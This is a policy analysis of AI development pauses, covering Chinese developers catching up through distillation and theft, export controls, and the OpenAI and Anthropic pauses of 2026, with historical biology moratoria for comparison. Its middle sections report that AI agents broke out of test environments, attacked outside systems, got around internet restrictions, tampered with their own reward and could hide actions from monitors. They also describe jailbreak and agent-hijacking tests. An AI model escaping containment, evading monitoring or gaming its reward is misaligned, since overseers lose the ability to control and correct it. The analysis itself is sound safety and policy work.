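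Copying is often quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, other developers produced reasoning models of their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But a follower that learns a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months. Z.ai and MiniMax also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research.

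Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, probably helps Chinese developers more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and its *2028* paper describes developers in China opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs. Anthropic is an interested party, but it also cites a former researcher at the Chinese company ByteDance, who said that Chinese developers use distillation to avoid building their own sources of training data.

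Distillation requires a modest amount of data. A developer can distil DeepSeek's model R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. The amount of compute saved is less certain. Distilling R1 into smaller models produced a several-fold saving on a test of graduate-level science but an enormous one on a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving for broad capabilities, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

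Distillation also has limits. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while the largest distilled model scored 62.1% and the smallest 33.8%. Training on another model's answers cannot fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. This would fit the results for Kimi K3, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness on ExploitBench.

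Followers therefore depend on the leaders, but they would not necessarily slow down as soon as the leaders stopped. Although a pause would deprive them of new models to learn from, they could keep distilling the ones already on sale until they caught up. A follower six months behind that kept its full speed for three months and then dropped to half speed would catch up in nine months, rather than the 12 it would take at half speed throughout. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year may therefore be too long, unless American companies also restricted access to their best existing models.

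Overtaking the leader would be harder than catching up. Epoch AI points out that copying and distillation mainly help a developer catch up, and that it needs new methods of its own to have a chance of getting ahead.

A pause by one company would slow followers much less. If Anthropic stopped, Chinese developers and Anthropic's American rivals could still learn from new models by OpenAI and Google.

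Theft could matter even more than distillation. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies are far from secure against other governments, so China might steal a much more capable model soon after an American company built it. Slowing capability work might give the United States a longer lead when the most dangerous models arrive, but only if companies use the time to improve their security quickly.

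### What export controls have done

Once a follower has less to learn from others, its speed depends more on its own compute. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*).

Anthropic argues that American controls on AI chips have worked. It cites an analysis of company plans, which projects that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese developers have also said that a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints. Anthropic benefits from controls on its competitors, so it has more reason than these executives to exaggerate how well the controls are working.

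The controls also have large gaps. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic wants to close both routes, and says this would also hinder distillation because training on another model's outputs still takes a lot of compute.

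So far the controls have not produced a steadily growing lead. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. It thinks neither gap is likely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and the compute gap could widen as American companies build larger data centres. Tang Jie, chief executive of Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI is much less sure about the period beyond three years, because China may learn to make enough advanced chips itself. China would therefore still be short of chips throughout an American pause of a few months, but might not be by the end of a pause lasting many years.

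### Whether a capability follower is also behind on safety

Tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. CAISI sent it 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied 94% of the time in CAISI's testing, though the two tests may not have been identical. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent and develop attacks on known software flaws, without any openly malicious purpose.

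GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. It was fairly resistant to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. None of 31 published attacks worked on it. It resisted an automated system that kept generating new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as American closed models.

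These results suggest that a follower can match the leader's capabilities without matching its safety practice. GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, but it answered many more of the biology questions than the American models in CAISI's safeguard comparison, which included Opus 4.6. Z.ai probably gave biology a lower priority rather than lacking the knowledge to build safeguards, since it had trained the same model to refuse most malicious hacking requests.

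Chinese developers also publish less about safety. Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Companies may run tests without publishing them, so this count is better evidence of how open they are than of how much they test.

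In China, most new models for the public must pass a set of government tests before release (Chan, 2026, *China is scared of AI*). The rules mainly concern politically sensitive content, social stability, child safety and emotional dependence on chatbots. A Chinese developer could therefore test its models thoroughly and still be behind American developers on the catastrophic risks that a pause is meant to reduce.

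The largest difference in practice may be the decision to publish a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, add safeguards later or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, and that users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. CAISI's tests show only how GLM-5.2 behaves before anyone modifies it, so good results offer limited assurance of safety.

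Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can prepare. If American developers paused and Chinese ones kept going, this period would shrink, and the most capable model in the world might eventually be one that anyone could download and modify. This is a stronger safety argument against a long unilateral pause than the loss of capability alone. But it depends on Chinese developers still releasing the weights of their best models, and Anthropic says they seem to be moving away from this.

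### How China received the pacing proposals

Chinese officials and commentators responded to the September 2026 proposals with suspicion. When asked about a slowdown, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper the governance of AI. He called on all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively. In the remarks Qi reports, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

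The analysts Qi interviewed for the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the proposals a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. These comments show how Chinese state media presented the proposals, but are poor evidence of what the government would accept in private talks.

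Chan offers a less conspiratorial explanation for the lack of interest. Chinese companies also work on AI that improves itself, but they have limited compute and think it will be a long time before progress could escape human control. Policymakers seem to agree and are focusing on secure supply chains and wider use of AI. Chan sees no reason for them to accept a slowdown to prevent a crisis they do not expect soon. If anything, the companies are trying to move faster to catch up.

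The AI Futures Project is more hopeful that China might follow an American slowdown, because China also wants AI development to be safe. Chan gives some evidence that China wants this. The head of its main security agency warned that AI-led cyberattacks now threatened critical infrastructure, and pointed to recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. President Xi Jinping spoke of the risk of "loss of control" in July, and a senior cybersecurity official later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing incidents in which American models had broken out of their test environments.

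But fear of attacks by American models could also give China a reason to want equally capable models of its own. Chan thinks cooperation should start with each country acknowledging which risks the other takes seriously, before any debate about a global slowdown. He considers cyberattacks and AI systems acting outside human control the most promising subjects for talks because both governments worry about them.

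## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026

No country has paused AI development, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their own work in 2026. Their summer pauses followed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' computer systems. These cases are the closest so far to a trial of a unilateral pause, although both companies continued other work. Nearly everything known about what they stopped comes from their own statements.

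| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks, starting in July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October, for 11 days at most |
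| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's own safety requirements, once committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, whatever its competitors did. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now lists public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. These goals can encourage safety work, but they do not specify when training must stop.

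According to Quartz, Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would change who leads the field but would not start the wider deliberation Anthropic thought necessary. It wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. The company added that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, so a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

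A conditional promise to pause can hold where an unconditional one would fail, as in the game where developer A restarts if it catches B racing. But the condition also excuses a company from pausing for as long as any rival refuses to stop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay on Anthropic's announcements, dismisses the June position as a pledge Anthropic will never have to keep.

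In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training without waiting for the other. Both had found faults in the systems meant to contain their models and wanted to fix the faults before continuing. Stopping for that reason serves a company's own interests, so these pauses are poor evidence that a company would stop alone over a more distant danger.

### What OpenAI stopped

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest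 models it planned to release.

Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, had not been involved in the attack. But on 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller training runs and evaluations.

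OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released Astra in early September. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of that month. The larger runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so any capability lost to the delay would affect those versions more than Astra itself.

On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would never resume it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had also decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

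According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October and said this was 11 days after the pause began. That count must start on the day of the incident. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a disclosure on 25 September. If so, the wider pause lasted only about six days.

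OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September. OpenAI was training its most capable models again three days later. The company told Condon that it expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic moved many of its staff to security work before its summer pauses. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide drive that began in early April. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams could return to their old work once they met strict criteria, and most had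 done so by early summer.

In April Anthropic also froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It then stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal hacking tests. It also stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most reinforcement learning, but some environments were still waiting for human review or better monitoring.

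The public learned of this pause only afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic had insisted, days before OpenAI's announcement, that it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough. Judging by the dates in its post, Anthropic had probably stopped its higher-risk training by then. It may not have regarded this as slowing down, since most of its other work continued.

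The November delay was different because, by Amodei's account, no incident or suspected incident prompted it. Anthropic decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against weight theft than it had at the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security projects and that more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were following them. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Before it adopts major algorithmic advances in training, it is also assessing whether they are safe and whether it can still monitor models that use them.

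The essay also describes a hold on the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the hold will last until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse. Anthropic had already kept one model, Mythos, from general release between February and June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic could keep using and improving Mythos during those months, so the loss was mainly commercial.

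### Interruptions to safety work

The summer and September pauses also stopped some safety research. OpenAI's emergency restrictions in July covered any research that let a frontier model execute code or reach the internet, whatever its purpose. In mid-August, a significant number of projects using Astra were still waiting to move into more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects first, which shortened their interruption but did not prevent it.

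OpenAI's September pause interfered with safety work more directly because it stopped evaluations and tool use for the company's most capable models. Developers use evaluations to find out whether a model behaves safely, and researchers who study agents need to watch them use tools. The main exception was red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, because OpenAI required more of it before resuming.

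Anthropic's pause prevented independent testers from running hacking evaluations on its unreleased models for a few weeks, while the company continued to train those models in environments it considered less risky. The models' hacking abilities therefore received less outside scrutiny just after the incidents had shown why it was needed.

These interruptions were hard to avoid because the experiments that reveal most about a dangerous model are often dangerous too. A hacking evaluation gives a capable model tools and weaker safeguards, and rewards persistence. If the security around it fails, the company has to stop the evaluation along with the training. Other safety research didn't have this problem. In August, for example, Anthropic published its study of automated alignment research, which used small open-weight models as subjects.

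A planned slowdown can protect more safety work. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capability research, but the wait does not apply to alignment, security or other safety research. The company has also had time to build secure clusters before it starts pretraining. Governments that want safety work to continue during a pause would therefore need to make sure beforehand that companies have secure places to do it.

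### Releases while work was paused

OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models during these months. OpenAI released Astra within days of restarting its large training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while its next pretraining run was on hold.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

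Google's model releases during Anthropic's delay do not establish that Google gained from it. A model released in November is the result of earlier training, and Google might have released the same models on the same dates if Anthropic had not delayed anything. The effect of Anthropic's delay will appear when its next generation of models arrives later than it otherwise would have. Likewise, OpenAI had done much of its work on Astra before its first pause, so Astra's performance is not a measure of how far the pause set OpenAI back.

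The same difficulty appears on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn software flaws into attacks. Kimi K3 was already far behind the leading American models on it in the summer. On 1 September OpenAI reported that Astra, with reduced safeguards, scored 100%, compared with an earlier average of about 76% for the leading American models. The American lead on this test was therefore larger after OpenAI's first pause than before it. Since some of the flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones, and it again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

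These results show that a two-week pause did not immediately give China the lead in hacking, but few people had predicted that it would. Nobody can observe how capable OpenAI's models would have been without the pause, and no similar company worked through the same months uninterrupted to serve as a comparison.

OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning add up to about three and a half weeks, though its largest run waited longer. Anthropic will lose at least six weeks of pretraining, which is longer than the gap of about a month between its best generally available model and OpenAI's in April. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thought that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it about as much as Anthropic had been slowed. If so, neither company gained much on the other, while Google and the Chinese developers gained on both.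 But the two companies stopped different stages of training, so the weeks lost may not be comparable.

Delays may also set companies back further than they used to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of progress now is like losing 12 weeks a year ago. Anthropic will not lose all six weeks, because its smaller-scale research continues.

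Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though a stock index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion by going public. A poorer company might find it harder to keep investors during a delay, and even Anthropic might during a much longer one.

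### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI used its first pause mainly to secure its research systems and expand monitoring. Before the pause, it monitored internal use of its frontier models and their main training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring of every reinforcement learning run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to stop the run.

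The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. It will continue long after the pause, so better safety practice may slow OpenAI a little even when it is not pausing anything. In its two posts, OpenAI does not say what it did with the chips freed by the delayed training. This matters because most of the benefit of a pause in Gan's model came from giving research compute to safety.

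Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests. It refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining, and it could not have started and finished those projects in a two-week pause. It published no scores for Astra from before the pause, so the results don't show how much the extra time helped.

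The September incident is also evidence that the August work was incomplete. OpenAI had strengthened its network controls before it restarted the large run, yet 23 days later a model got past its internet restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after one of them acknowledged the alert. Better alignment in Astra also did not guarantee that its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, would behave well, and OpenAI shelved that model over concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

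OpenAI spent the second pause testing its defences more aggressively. Teams of AI agents tried to escape from its research systems and found previously unknown flaws that let them do so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. Its developers have since released a corrected version, so OpenAI's rivals can also benefit from the security work done during the pause.

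At Anthropic, the clearest benefit came from the April freeze. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the training environments then in use, including broken tasks and tasks in which a model could cheat. They reinstated these environments only after fixing them. The freeze gave a specific group of staff time to do a limited set of checks, and Anthropic did not have to stop all training.

Anthropic later tested why this mattered by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment suggests that carefully checking environments can prevent serious misalignment, but it required a highly capable model and real training data, which few outside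 researchers have.

Despite the spring effort, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The estimate covered the period to 15 July, before the company disclosed the summer incidents. Anthropic's safety practice may have improved during those months, but more slowly than the danger from its models grew.

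Some of the new safety practices spread between competitors. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found its incidents there. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt precautions that include isolating the test environment, trying to break out of it before the evaluation begins, and monitoring the model in real time. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in promising to give embedded outside evaluators access. A company can evidently influence its rivals' safety practices while part of its own work is paused, although both companies were still among the leaders. Amodei thinks a company has more of this influence when it leads, but still has some when it does not.

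### Who can verify a pause

Outsiders have little independent evidence about the November delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see pretraining begin. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway.

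Some evidence counts against this suspicion. In its IPO filing on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did reschedule some work, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But the filing does not establish how much capability research continued during the delay.

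The 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment, is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and some work serves both safety and capability. An evaluator with continuing access could see what staff do with a new model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But Mowshowitz says in his newsletter, thezvi, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

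Outside reviewers have still found important problems. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes. Separately, Anthropic has given METR access to staff and confidential records, initially for eight weeks, to investigate Anthropic's own incidents.

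No outside body decides when either company's safeguards are good enough for it to continue. OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming in August and October. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Its own leaders will make that judgement while Google and OpenAI continue training models.

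## What pauses in biology did to research and its safety rules

The AI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, which was too short for rivals to overtake whoever stopped or for anyone to write new rules. Biologists have paused for much longer, and enough years have passed since to see what followed.

| Research | Who stopped | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists worldwide, voluntarily | Until a meeting early in 1975 | About 7 months |
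| Embryonic stem cells, 2001–09 | US federal funders, for new cell lines | Indefinite | 7 years 7 months |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012–13 | Flu researchers, voluntarily | 60 days | About a year |
| Gain-of-function virus research, 2014–17 | US federal funders | 12 months | 3 years 2 months |

The recombinant DNA and H5N1 pauses were agreements among scientists in several countries, so they resemble a coordinated pause in AI. The other two limited American public funding, so they resemble a unilateral pause, except that federal rules let researchers with other funding continue.

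### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1974 they could insert it into the bacterium *E. coli*, which then copied it. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, so a dangerous new gene might spread. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

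The rest of the field could continue. The letter asked researchers only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Its signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose experiments had helped create the field. The signatories admitted that nobody had demonstrated any harm. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to contain them and write guidelines. The pause therefore began with a programme of safety work and a date for a meeting to review it.

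Some scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No rival therefore gained ground by continuing, and the case provides no evidence of how much one would have gained.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume research on recombinant DNA. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed to restart most of the work, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Minimal-risk experiments required little more than white coats, safe pipettes and a ban on eating, while high-risk ones required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Precautions were to be stricter at first and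 change as knowledge improved. The participants continued to defer a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes.

The participants' most promising safety measure was to breed bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and to use carriers of DNA that could grow only in those bacteria. They thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, and agreed to give the improved organisms to any investigator who wanted them. Laboratories in every country could therefore resume experiments more safely, no matter which laboratory did the breeding.

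The pause added much less to knowledge of the hazards. Berg and colleagues wrote in the statement that the risks had proved extremely hard to evaluate, and that scientists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survive elsewhere. Part of the problem was that molecular biologists, who build recombinant DNA, do not generally study infection or ecology. The pause gave them time for this kind of safety research but not the skills, so they would have to work with people who had them.

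Scientists from the countries that paused also wrote the first rules. The committee that organised Asilomar consisted of four Americans, one of whom worked at the NIH, and Sydney Brenner of Britain's Medical Research Council. The NIH issued guidelines in 1976, and *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the meeting's containment rules as the model for them. A British working party had already reported to Parliament a month before Asilomar, and national bodies in many countries were drafting their own codes. The Asilomar statement asked scientists to use its proposals as a guide until those codes were ready. American researchers thus kept a great deal of influence during the pause, though their foreign colleagues had paused too.

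### The American limits on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, using a method that destroys embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory, but not for creating or studying new ones. He objected on ethical grounds, so there was no safety research to exempt. States, companies and charities could still pay for any of this work.

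"Pause" is a loose description of this policy, because the federal government had never funded such research before. The Clinton administration had invited applications in 2000 but awarded no grants. But many scientists had expected more generous terms. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the lines they could now use, so few were of much use for developing treatments. Researchers on federal grants had to work with old material, somewhat as safety researchers in a long AI pause would have to work with old models.

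Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American research the policy prevented. They took 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells from an NIH review published just before the announcement and counted the later papers that cited them each year. They treated each citing paper as a sign that someone was building on the early discoveries, and used its main author's address to identify where.

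A fall in the American share of these papers would not have been enough evidence of the policy's effect, because science was becoming more international anyway. Furman and colleagues therefore made the same count for 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American researchers had pioneered both RNA interference and stem cell research in 1998, and scientists considered the two fields about equally important. No new policy affected RNA interference, and stem cell researchers could not easily switch to it.

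The calculation works roughly like this, with invented numbers. Suppose American and foreign scientists start out level in both fields. A few years later, each group publishes 200 papers a year that build on RNA interference, but on stem cells the Americans publish 120 and the foreigners 200. Based on RNA interference, we would expect the Americans to publish 200 stem cell papers a year too, so their output is 40% below that.

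The real shortfall was about that large. Furman and colleagues put American output at 35% to 40% below the expected level over the whole period after the policy, but this average hides a deep fall and a recovery:

| Years | American shortfall |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

By 2007 American output was statistically indistinguishable from foreign output, although the gap may not have closed completely. The August announcement can explain little of the fall in 2001, because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues suspect that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged researchers. The new administration had also put the first grant applications on hold.

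The result does not depend entirely on using RNA interference as the comparison field. Furman and colleagues found a similar fall and recovery when they compared the stem cell papers with adjacent papers in the same journals. A comparison with research on adult and animal stem cells showed a clear American decline only in 2002 and 2003. But scientists moved easily between those fields and embryonic stem cells, so the policy probably affected those fields too.

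Researchers at leading universities and those with foreign co-authors led the recovery. Output at the 25 leading American universities fell by about 33% on average and then recovered almost completely after 2003, while output at other American institutions fell by 46% and recovered only in part. Leading universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept this work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. Output by researchers with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State funding probably mattered less at first, because New Jersey, the first state to award grants, did so only in December 2005.

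By contrast, in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and found no significant overall effect on American research. The table breaks down the papers in three fields by countries' stem cell policies.

| Stem cell policy | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
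|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal limits) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues also found an early American lag, but only 42 papers on these cells appeared worldwide in the first five years, so those years hardly affect a total for the whole period. American researchers fell well behind while the field was small and caught up as it grew.

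Countries that banned much of the research did worse. Germany and Japan each produced 4% of the papers on embryonic stem cells, at most about half their share in the other two fields. The bans may not be the whole reason, since countries that ban such research may also have fewer scientists who want to do it. Classifying the countries also took judgement, as Vakili and colleagues count Japan as constrained while Furman and colleagues list it as permissive. Still, the contrast suggests that the Americans recovered because the limits left them other ways to pay for the work.

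Rivals tried to take advantage. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their commitment to the field, and scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them an opening. These rivals gained most in creating new cell lines, the work that the policy had singled out. The American share of that work fell, even while American research as a whole kept pace. But no single rival came close to overtaking the United States, and Britain was second with 8% of all papers.

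The United States led the research, but its rule did not spread. Of the 44 other countries that Vakili and colleagues classified, 34 had flexible policies. Germany allowed research on existing lines but banned the creation of new ones, while Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden were more permissive. Policies also differed among American states, with Louisiana banning the research and California funding it. The British approach did not become a common international rule either, and scientists who worked across borders had to comply with several sets of rules. Each government seems to have followed its own ethical views, regardless of its standing in the research.

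### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams caused alarm by altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. They said their work would show how a pandemic might begin. Critics feared that the virus might escape or someone might copy it to make a weapon. In January 2012 the leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days.

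The researchers did not end the pause until January 2013, as CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports. The pause applied to new experiments but not to publishing the results of old ones. An American advisory board first urged two journals to omit key details from their papers on the work, then reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in full halfway through the pause. Other laboratories could therefore learn from the leaders' latest results while the leaders' own experiments were paused. An AI developer that pauses but keeps selling its best model is in a similar position.

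The researchers restarted at different times. In their letter ending the pause, they said that nobody should resume in a country that had not yet decided on its conditions for the work (Breindl, 2013, *Post-Discussion, Scientists End Voluntary Avian Flu Moratorium*). The Netherlands and China were ready, as were other European Union countries in principle. Canada would allow the work in laboratories of the highest biosafety level. The United States and Japan were still reviewing their policies, so Kawaoka had to wait, while Fouchier expected to begin again within weeks.

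Slower rule-making put an American laboratory behind its main foreign rival. But the NIH had funded both teams, so Fouchier could restart only the work it did not pay for. The American government could delay research in another country because it supplied some of the money. It can't use funding to delay a Chinese AI company's work, although its control of advanced chips gives it another form of leverage.

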